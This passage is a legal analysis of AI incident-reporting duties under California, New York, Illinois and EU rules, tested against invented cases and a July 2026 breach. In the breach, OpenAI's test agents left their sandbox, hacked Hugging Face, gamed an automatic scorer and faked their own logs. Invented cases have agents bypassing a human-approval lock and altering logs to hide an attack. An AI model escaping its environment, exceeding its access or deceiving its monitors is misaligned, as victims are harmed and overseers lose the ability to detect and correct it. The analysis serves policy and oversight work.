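In the water utility example, the engineer sees at 2.20 a.m. that an agent has entered the utility's control system. This is probably a loss of control, but it has not injured anyone. Unless the agent has also deceived its developer in the way SB 53 describes, this is not yet a critical safety incident, and the law does not require the company to warn anyone about the water. The duty would begin when the first person fell ill, if illness counts as bodily injury.

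A court could not easily avoid this result, because the notice rule uses a term that the Act defines. It might still try, because a rule about imminent death makes little sense if it usually applies only after an injury.

The bill's history suggests how the gap arose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the July 2025 version counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, with or without an injury. That version also counted deception of the developer, without any test of catastrophic risk. The committee proposed the 24-hour notice as an amendment to that version, under which the notice could have given a real warning.

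By September, legislators had added the injury requirement for weights and the risk test for deception, while the 24-hour notice still depended on the definition. The committee listed the narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. It did not mention any effect on the notice, so legislators may have overlooked it.

| Kind of incident | Actual harm needed? | Conduct alone enough? | July 2025 draft |
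|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, or their modification or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury | No | Conduct alone was enough |
| Harm from a realised catastrophic risk | Yes, injury or property damage, probably above the catastrophic thresholds | No | Harm needed |
| Loss of control | Yes, death or bodily injury | No | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights |
| Deception of the developer | No | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Conduct alone was enough |

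One amendment widened the law by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50. But the law counts only harm from a single incident, whereas the July draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered the agent that defrauds 50,000 people.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter keeps part of the wider definition, so a theft of model weights also counts there if it causes property damage. This helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not change what companies have to report.

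### New York's two definitions

The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered the broader "safety incidents", which had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as MultiState's *The RAISE Act* quotes the test. An earlier print of the bill, S. 6953-A, published by the New York State Senate, lists four kinds of event that could meet this test:

- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that no user requested
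- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

Hochul signed a later version of the bill, so some of the wording may differ. None of these events had to injure anyone to count. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the sponsor's June 2025 announcement, published by the New York State Senate, gives the theft of a dangerous model and a model behaving dangerously as examples of reportable incidents. The break-in at the water utility would probably have qualified at 2.20 a.m., because an agent tampering with drinking water is good evidence of increased risk.

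According to Willkie (2025), the December version would have required developers to notify the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as well as the attorney general.

In other ways, New York's December version was narrower than California's law. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) therefore described California's definition of catastrophic risk as wider. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the December version also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it.

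The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed these causation tests and the whole category of safety incidents. In the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the four kinds of critical safety incident match California's word for word. The definition of catastrophic risk does too, including its thresholds, exclusions and rule on share prices.

The two laws differ mainly in how they use the definition:

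- New York requires a report once the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In California the developer must have discovered the incident.
- California protects employees who report violations, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.
- California encourages voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold. New York left this out.
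- New York's DFS office can write rules under the Act. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers, and it can only recommend changes.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the DFS office can set "additional reporting or publication requirements". It might use this power to ask for reports of escapes that injure nobody, but a company could object that a regulator cannot widen a definition that the legislature chose to narrow.

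The legislatures also described the purpose of reporting differently. California's found that reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's finding is almost the same but includes only "monitor effectively". These findings create no duties, but the difference makes it slightly harder to argue that New York meant its reports to start an emergency response.

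Some summaries of the two laws are slightly wrong on points that could decide a case. Gluck includes loss of property under California's loss-of-control clause, but the reporting definition covers only death and bodily injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* applies the "materially increased" test to models that evade control, but the statute does not.

### Illinois

Illinois uses the same definition as California and New York, so a company can expect an event that falls outside it in California to fall outside it in the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, stolen weights and loss of control count only if they result in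 death or bodily injury. A realised catastrophic risk counts only if it causes actual harm, and deception only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The thresholds are again more than 50 people or $1 billion. The exclusions also follow those in the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers send their reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

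### Two invented cases

Suppose a company in Oakland is testing how well an agent can detect security flaws in a practice network. The agent finds a working password, enters the servers of a payroll firm in Denver and copies files for nine hours before an engineer stops it. The payroll firm spends $3 million on repairs, but nobody is injured.

The break-in is an autonomous cyberattack, which can count as a catastrophic risk, but $3 million is 0.3% of the $1 billion threshold. The company has probably lost control of the agent, but loss of control counts only if it causes an injury. If the agent used an open connection and the company's logs recorded everything, it did not deceive its developer either. California law would therefore not require a report, and California officials reached the same conclusion about the Hugging Face breach. The state's proposal to add loss-of-control incidents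 would probably make the break-in reportable.

Now suppose that the agent also altered the logs, so that the engineers saw ordinary test traffic for those nine hours. It has deceived its developer to evade monitoring, and the company designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so only the risk requirement is still in question. The stronger argument is that the incident meets it, because an agent able to hide a real cyberattack from its developer for nine hours could also hide an attack on a hospital or a power grid. The company could respond that breaking into payroll files shows nothing about mass casualties. It should report the incident, but it would be deciding alone and might reasonably fear that reporting concedes a catastrophic risk.

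Whether the incident must be reported therefore depends almost entirely on the altered logs rather than the break-in. This is odd, because the payroll firm suffers the same damage whether or not the logs are altered. The focus on deception also makes the clause less useful as a warning, because the better the deception works, the later the developer will discover it.

In the other case, hackers copy a model's weights on a Monday. The police seize the only known stolen copy on Thursday, and examiners find that nobody has run it. The weights clause describes this kind of access, but the theft has caused no death or injury. The deception clause does not apply because people, not the model, deceived the company.

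The theft would not be a realised catastrophic risk, even though SB 53 counts intangible property and the company might have spent more than $1 billion on the model. The company still has its own copy, and the hackers did the stealing, so the model did none of the things that the definition requires. If the company's share price collapsed when the news came out, that loss would not count either.

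The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made the theft reportable as soon as the company discovered it. New York's December version would probably have done so too, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as is likely for a model that could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Under the present laws, the company does not have to report the theft while it waits to see whether the police found every copy. If another copy turns up a year later and somebody uses it to injure a person, the theft becomes reportable then.

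## When each reporting clock starts and how long it runs

A company has between 24 hours and 15 days to report an event that meets a law's definition of a reportable incident. The laws start counting at different moments, so the deadline under one law can pass before the clock under another starts.

| Law and kind of incident | Time limit | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
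| Article 73: death | 10 days | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| Article 73: other serious incidents | 15 days | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| Code: death | 10 days | Same |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
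| Code: updates on an unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks | The signatory sends its initial report |
| Code: final report | 60 days | The incident is resolved |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
| New York: critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that it occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
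| New York: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
| Illinois: critical safety incident | 72 hours | A critical safety incident |
| Illinois: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An incident that poses this risk |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. In Illinois, the duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) also gives 72 hours as the state's ordinary reporting limit.

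The EU's 15-day limit is stricter than California's. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 73, a provider must report "immediately" once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The number of days is only an outer limit, so a provider that is sure of the cause on the second day and reports on the fifteenth has probably broken the law. California's SB 53 doesn't require an immediate report, so a developer that knows everything on the first day may wait two weeks. Under the text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the same limits apply to providers that report to the AI Office instead of a national regulator.

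The two-day limit for critical infrastructure may rarely apply to the AI systems that help run it. Other EU laws already require operators of water, gas, heating and electricity networks to report disruptions, with a first notice due within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for AI systems in these networks, the AI Act still requires reports only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. This exemption is broader than the one in Article 73, which applies only if the AI provider is subject to one of those other laws.

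### What starts the clock

Article 73's outer limit runs from the moment the provider becomes aware of the incident, so the provider cannot gain time by investigating the cause for longer. A provider can be aware of a "serious incident" before it knows that its AI system was responsible. Otherwise, the outer limit would start only when the provider already had to report immediately, and it would serve no purpose.

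The article also mentions the awareness of "the deployer", the organisation that uses the system. If a hospital's knowledge started the provider's clock, the provider could miss a two-day deadline before it had heard of the incident. The draft guidance suggests a more sensible reading, in which the deployer's awareness matters for the deployer's own report. A deployer must tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, and if the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the duty to report.

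Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the clock starts when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. This may be weeks after it learns of the incident itself, for example from news reports of a crashed hospital network. But the signatory cannot wait for proof, because it must also report incidents in which it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

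California's clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts earlier, when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day limit, with a report due only when an incident had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders obtained a 72-hour limit and the "reasonable belief" test instead.

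The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives two starting points joined by "or": the developer's determination and the facts that support a reasonable belief. It seems that a company that has learned such facts can't wait for its own determination, even if it has avoided drawing a conclusion. The facts almost always come before a formal conclusion, and the second starting point would be useless if companies could ignore it.

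None of the reporting provisions specifies whose knowledge starts the clock. If an engineer recognises an incident on Friday night and the general counsel hears of it on Monday, the two possible starting points are more than two days apart, most of New York's 72 hours. A company would be unwise to count from Monday, since recognising incidents is part of the engineer's job. It is less clear whether the clock starts when an automated monitor raises an alarm that no human reads.

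### One death under four sets of rules

Suppose that in 2028 a New York company sells an agent that dispatches ambulances in Lyon. The agent runs on the company's own frontier model, and the company has signed the Code. A software lock requires a person to approve every cancellation.

On day 0, the agent bypasses the lock and cancels an ambulance, and the patient dies. On day 4, the ambulance service tells the company that a patient died because an ambulance never came, but does not yet know why it never came. On day 6, the company's engineers read the logs and see that the agent cancelled the ambulance and apparently bypassed the lock. On day 27, an internal review confirms that the agent escaped its user's control and that this caused the death.

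Assuming that bypassing the lock counts as a loss of control, the deadlines as they stand today would be:

| Rules | Clock starts | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Day 6 | Day 9 |
| Article 73 | Day 4 | Day 14, but immediately once the company suspects its agent on day 6 |
| Code of Practice | Day 6 | Day 16 |
| California, if the company discovers the incident in the logs | Day 6 | Day 21 |
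| California, if the company discovers the incident in the review | Day 27 | Day 42 |

On the last reading, California's clock starts three weeks after New York's and almost two weeks after the final deadline under Article 73. Cal OES might read about the death 33 days after the DFS office does. The earlier date for California is more convincing here, because the logs already show what happened and courts are to interpret SB 53 liberally. But if the logs were ambiguous, the company could honestly say that it discovered the incident only through the review, and California's law sets no deadline for finishing a review.

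### Who receives the 24-hour notice

The rules are least specific about who receives the report with the shortest deadline. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the developer chooses an authority that suits the incident, such as the police, and does not have to choose Cal OES.

This flexibility is useful when the people who can help are outside California. If an agent is changing the settings of infusion pumps at a hospital in Ohio, an official in California would only have to pass the message on to someone there. But SB 53 doesn't specify an office or telephone number to contact. A developer could probably comply by calling a local police officer who has no instructions for handling the report, and nothing in the reporting section requires the police to tell Cal OES.

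The notice can also come later than "24 hours" suggests, because the clock starts when the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk, which may be days after it discovers the incident itself. If the developer finds an escaped agent on Monday and realises on Friday that the agent can reach the pumps, the notice is due on Saturday.

Under SB 53, a developer that has given an urgent notice should still have to file the ordinary 15-day report. The law makes that report "subject to" the rule on urgent notices, which could also be read to mean that the urgent notice replaces it. Cal OES might then never be officially told about the most dangerous incidents. The law firm Wiley rejects that reading of New York's almost identical text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer that has told the police must still report to the DFS office within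 72 hours. In California, the second report could come two weeks after the first.

### Adding up the delay

The time between the start of an incident and the government's response is a sum:

total delay = time to detect + time to attribute + time to report + time to assess and act

Detecting means noticing that something is wrong, and attributing means working out that the company's own model is responsible. The authority carries out the last part. A legal deadline limits only the time to report, unless the clock starts when the company first notices the incident, as under Article 73. The deadline then covers attribution as well.

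Two hypothetical attacks show how much the deadline matters. In the first, an agent enters a hospital's network at midnight and finishes its damage by 6 a.m. In the second, copies of an agent break into one hospital after another for 42 days. In both cases someone is injured almost immediately, so the state definitions do not delay the report. The table assumes that attribution comes before the clock starts and that the company uses all the time the law allows.

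| | Six-hour attack | Six-week attack, detected on day 5 | Six-week attack, detected on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 1 hour | 5 days | 30 days |
| Time to attribute | 1 hour | 3 days | 3 days |
| Time to assess and act | 2 hours | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total without reporting time | 4 hours | 10 days | 35 days |
| Response under a 24-hour limit | 22 hours too late | Day 11, with 31 days of attack left | Day 36, with 6 days left |
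| Response under a 72-hour limit | 70 hours too late | Day 13, with 29 days left | Day 38, with 4 days left |
| Response under a 15-day limit | About 15 days too late | Day 25, with 17 days left | Day 50, 8 days too late |

Neither the deadlines in force nor the 48 hours proposed in California would guarantee a response during the six-hour attack. The other steps take four hours, so the company would have to report within two hours. It might do so anyway, and Article 73 would require it to, because it calls for reporting "immediately". If the company took five hours to notice the attack, even an instant report would come too late.

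For the six-week attack detected on day 5, cutting the legal deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the response forward by 12 days, which is 29% of the attack's duration. Cutting it further to 24 hours gains only two more days.

If the company detects the attack on day 30, a report filed at a 15-day limit comes too late to stop it, while one filed at a 72-hour limit prevents the last four days of it. The main problem is then late detection. Detecting the attack a day earlier helps as much as reporting it a day earlier, but detection could be up to 30 days faster, and reporting under a 72-hour limit could be at most three days faster.

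A deadline can guarantee a timely response only if it is shorter than the duration of the attack minus the time taken by the other three steps. For the three columns, that means less than 2 hours, 32 days and 7 days, respectively. Legislators can do this calculation, but they have to guess how fast companies will detect incidents, and none of the laws sets a time limit for detection.

The Code comes closest to requiring companies to look for incidents. Signatories agree to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to make it easier for customers and other outsiders to report them. New York requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method. The reporting clock may therefore never start for a company with poor monitoring.

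The authority's speed can matter more than a small change in the reporting deadline. Article 73 gives a market surveillance authority seven days to take measures. If it used all seven instead of the two assumed above, the added five-day delay would be more than twice the two days saved by shortening the reporting limit from 72 hours to 24.

The definition of an incident can also delay the government's response. Suppose the company detects the six-week attack on day 5 and attributes it by day 8, but the first injury comes on day 28. Under New York's law, the company may not have to report the attack as a loss of control until day 31, three days after the injury. The response would then come on day 33 instead of day 13. That 20-day delay is longer than the 12 days New York saves by having a 72-hour limit instead of California's 15 days.

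### Early reports and accuracy

The best argument for a long deadline is that early findings are unreliable. Suppose a developer discovers at 1 a.m. that traffic from its servers is breaking into a hospital's network. At 3 a.m. its engineers blame an agent they are testing. By the next afternoon they have found that a criminal was using a stolen customer password and that the agent was not involved. An official who acted on the 3 a.m. explanation might have ordered the company to stop the test, which would have left the attack running. With 15 days to report, the company could have sent a correct account.

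But the company was wrong only about the cause. At 3 a.m. it already knew that its servers were attacking a particular hospital. A short alert with that fact, a telephone number and the words "cause unknown" would still have been accurate the next day, and it would have been enough for the hospital to disconnect the affected machines.

All the rules leave some room for a short first alert. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one, but sets no deadline for the second. Under the Code, a signatory can state in its initial report that some required information is still missing. According to act legal, the duty is "to report what is known".

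The state forms are short. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes much the same list for Illinois. An engineer could fill in most of it in ten minutes. Explaining why the event qualifies will probably take longer, because that is a question for a lawyer. That explanation is also one of the less useful items in an emergency, and the required contents do not include whether the danger is continuing or who else might be at risk.

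Companies may also fear a penalty for getting the first report wrong. New York prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should cover an honest mistake in a hurried first report.

In the EU, a provider that wants to start patching and testing at once has a reason to report first. Until it has told the authorities, Article 73 bars it from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations.

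The rules are weakest after the first report. In California and New York, a developer that discovers new information "may" file an amended report, so it has no express duty to correct one that has become badly misleading. The Code requires updates, but only every four weeks. A signatory that reported the six-week attack on day 13, the last day the Code allows, would not owe an update until day 41, one day before the attack ended. If it learned on day 15 that the agent had also entered a children's hospital, it could arguably wait until then to report it, because the Code sometimes lets signatories combine similar incidents in one report.

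A smaller problem is that, according to act legal, the Commission's form for these reports lacks the clear field one would expect for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. An official may therefore not know whether an alarming statement is the company's first guess or its considered view.

A short first alert therefore also needs a deadline for correcting it. The law could require a company to send a correction within 24 hours of learning that the danger is greater than it first reported, or that someone else is under attack. Sending the correction would take a few minutes, and the full explanation could still come weeks later.

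## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach tested against the laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They spent about two and a half days inside its systems and copied private code and data, but injured nobody. OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, so no reporting deadline that started then could have helped stop it.

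OpenAI could have given an earlier warning, because its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but none of the laws clearly required the company to report them.

### Chronology

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access |
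| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | Agents break into an application that another organisation runs on the cloud service Modal |
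| 11 July | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run their first commands there at 16:07 |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | Agents set off an alert inside OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
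| 23 July | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first. On Thursday 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It had already removed the intruder and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI model was behind the attack, so its report could not have led the police to OpenAI.

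OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. The alert on 19 July was about agents' activity in the company's own systems, and staff at first saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed the match. Without the activity that triggered the alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection, and no reporting clock would have started in the meantime.

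Sources date the start of the breach differently because they count from different events. OpenAI's account of the intrusion begins on 8 July, when agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The Next Web puts the escape in "late July", which is when OpenAI disclosed it. The start could also be dated to 26 May, when agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

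Outside researchers have checked only the later events. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to research *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the period they examined began on 26 June and that they agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew.

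The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account for the signs in May and most of June. OpenAI is fairly candid in it, conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the account may still be incomplete.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the homeland security division of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". As reported, neither of them went through the law's definition clause by clause.

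Most of the clauses are easy to apply. The clauses on loss of control and stolen weights require a death or injury, and there was none, although OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense. Neither company's account suggests harm close to the thresholds for a catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is harder, because it does not require a victim. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR investigation describes multi-day efforts by the agents to trick the test's automatic scorer, during which they also tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local reports that they faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks like a deceptive technique for getting around the developer's monitoring.

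KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That description is probably too broad, because the exception covers tests of deception and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

OpenAI would have a better defence in arguing that the incident did not meet the clause's requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could say that the agents were only cheating in an exam, and the state could answer that they had also hacked an outside company and tried to falsify records of what they had done. Much would depend on whether the false records could have misled OpenAI's security staff or only the scorer.

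So Snow was right about loss of control, but his conclusion about deception is less certain. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. If OpenAI discovered the log tampering only through those investigations, it did so by 26 August at the latest, and a report under the deception clause would have been due by 10 September.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach, because it also counted damage to property rights, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and lost copies of private code. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered it too.

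A finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) may help explain why testing received little attention. The finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, but OpenAI never deployed the model that did most of the damage in this breach.

New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July. If it had been, it probably would not have required a report either, because its definition of a reportable incident is identical to California's. The December 2025 version of the Act, which had a broader definition, probably would have required one.

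### Whether EU law required a report

Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover the breach because the agents were in internal testing and were not a high-risk system on the EU market. Even on the earliest reading of its start date, the article did not apply until August.

Article 55, the duty for general-purpose models, had applied since August 2025. Whether it covered the breach depends on what each model did. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but OpenAI was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. Agents running on this version executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied rows from a private dataset. The Code of Practice treats versions with reduced safeguards as part of the same model, so GPT-5.6 Sol's role alone can be enough to require OpenAI to report the breach.

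A second model, which OpenAI used only for internal research, drove most of the attack. OpenAI called it a "prerelease model" in its July announcement, quoted by Common Dreams, but the August report describes it as a prototype "not intended for release". The difference matters because the legal case for a duty to report is much weaker for a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the breach. This gives some support to the doubts about future incidents in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026).

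Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the breach. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes experts who consider testing before release exempt, and a Commission official who believes the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The official's reading would close the gap for research models, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions.

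Article 3(49) on its own gives weak support for a duty to report. The breach killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. It might have infringed data-protection obligations if the stolen files contained personal data, but neither company has said they did. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

The Code fits the breach much better, because it lists cyberattacks as a form of serious cybersecurity breach. This one would be hard to call minor, since the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Under the wider reading of the Code, OpenAI had five days to report.

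### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI appears to have met that deadline. On 23 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from the company, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He declined to give details of the exchange, and EFE does not report the notification's date or legal basis.

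The notice may have arrived earlier. At a briefing on 31 July, which Foo (2026) also reported, an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents "before they become public". For OpenAI, this would mean 20 or 21 July, within about a day of linking its agents to the breach. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes the official as adding that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The first contact may therefore have been informal, with a formal report afterwards.

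Either way, the Commission learned of the breach within three days of the attribution. OpenAI reported promptly once it knew, but the attack had already been over for a week by then.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The spokesperson did not name them, so it is unclear whether they included Cal OES.

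### When each report would have been due

The following table applies the time limits to four possible starting dates. It assumes the event on each date was reportable, which is doubtful for 20 July in California and even more doubtful for the earlier dates. New York's limit is hypothetical for all four dates, and California's 48-hour limit is only a proposal.

| Time limit | From 26 May | From 27 June | From 5 July | From 20 July |
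|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (urgent notice, California and New York) | 27 May | 28 June | 6 July | 21 July |
| 48 hours (proposed in California) | 28 May | 29 June | 7 July | 22 July |
| 72 hours (New York) | 29 May | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |
| 5 days (Code, cybersecurity breach) | 31 May | 2 July | 10 July | 25 July |
| 15 days (California) | 10 June | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |

If the reporting deadlines are counted from 20 July, every report comes between 8 and 22 days after the attack ended. The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came more than eight days later. Even a report sent as soon as the attack was attributed would have come a week after it ended.

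A report in late July could still have been useful. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. An official who received a report by 25 July could have asked whether every version was accounted for while one was still running. A report on 4 August, California's deadline, would have come after the company had shut them all down.

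The result reverses if the reporting deadlines run from 26 May, the date of the earliest sign that OpenAI says its staff noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Every report, even California's with its 15-day deadline, would then have been due between 33 and 47 days before the attack ended.

The length of the deadline matters most for the administrator-level compromise, which OpenAI's staff found on 5 July. Under any of the deadlines of five days or less, a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after they had finished.

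### Whether an earlier report would have prevented the breach

An official who received a report in late May would have read that some agents had been exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not have. Predicting a serious cyberattack from that would have taken unusual foresight. OpenAI's own responders, who knew the systems, had stronger evidence on 27 June and still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI also says that in early July its leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents.

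By 5 July the evidence was much better, but OpenAI had also responded much better. It took the affected service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service before resuming the tests on 7 July. A report sent the next day might have reassured its reader. But agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July. An official could have prevented the breach by ordering that the tests stay paused until someone independent had checked the repairs. This fairly mild order would have stopped one kind of test for a week or two.

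Nobody can know whether an official would have given that order. The order would have required a law that made the compromise of a company's own test systems reportable and gave someone the power to delay a test. If the office receiving the report had technical staff, it might have asked why agents given a hacking test had taken over the system around them; otherwise, it would probably have filed the report away without following up.

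Better monitoring inside OpenAI might have prevented the breach without any report. The company claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI makes its claim in hindsight, and the time limits are targets, but a company that met them would act long before the shortest legal deadline.

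### Did the laws fail?

Many AI policy researchers regard the breach as a serious warning that the law missed. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called it a "quintessential warning shot" in a comment that Common Dreams reproduced, and OpenAI itself has used the phrase "warning shot". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued that the government "needs visibility" into what companies are building and should not have to hope that they volunteer safety information. The case supports him, because California officials learned the details of the breach from documents that OpenAI chose to publish and from researchers whose access it controlled.

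Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When a law covers so few events, officials cannot easily tell whether an absence of reports means that companies have had nothing to report or that they are ignoring the law.

The opposite view is that AI reporting law should leave a contained breach that injured no one to other laws. Hugging Face responded as hacked companies normally do, by removing the intruder, telling law enforcement and promising to contact any affected customers. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, finds that most of the rules for victims of cyberattacks apply unchanged. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law, neither of which is specific to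 AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the language of loss of control altogether. She argues that words like "rogue" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task and the access to carry it out. She has a point about the cause, since the agents seem to have been trying to raise their test score, not to escape for its own sake. But the cause matters little to Hugging Face or to whether officials should hear about the breach. A chemical plant likewise has to report a leak whether a saboteur or a badly set valve caused it.

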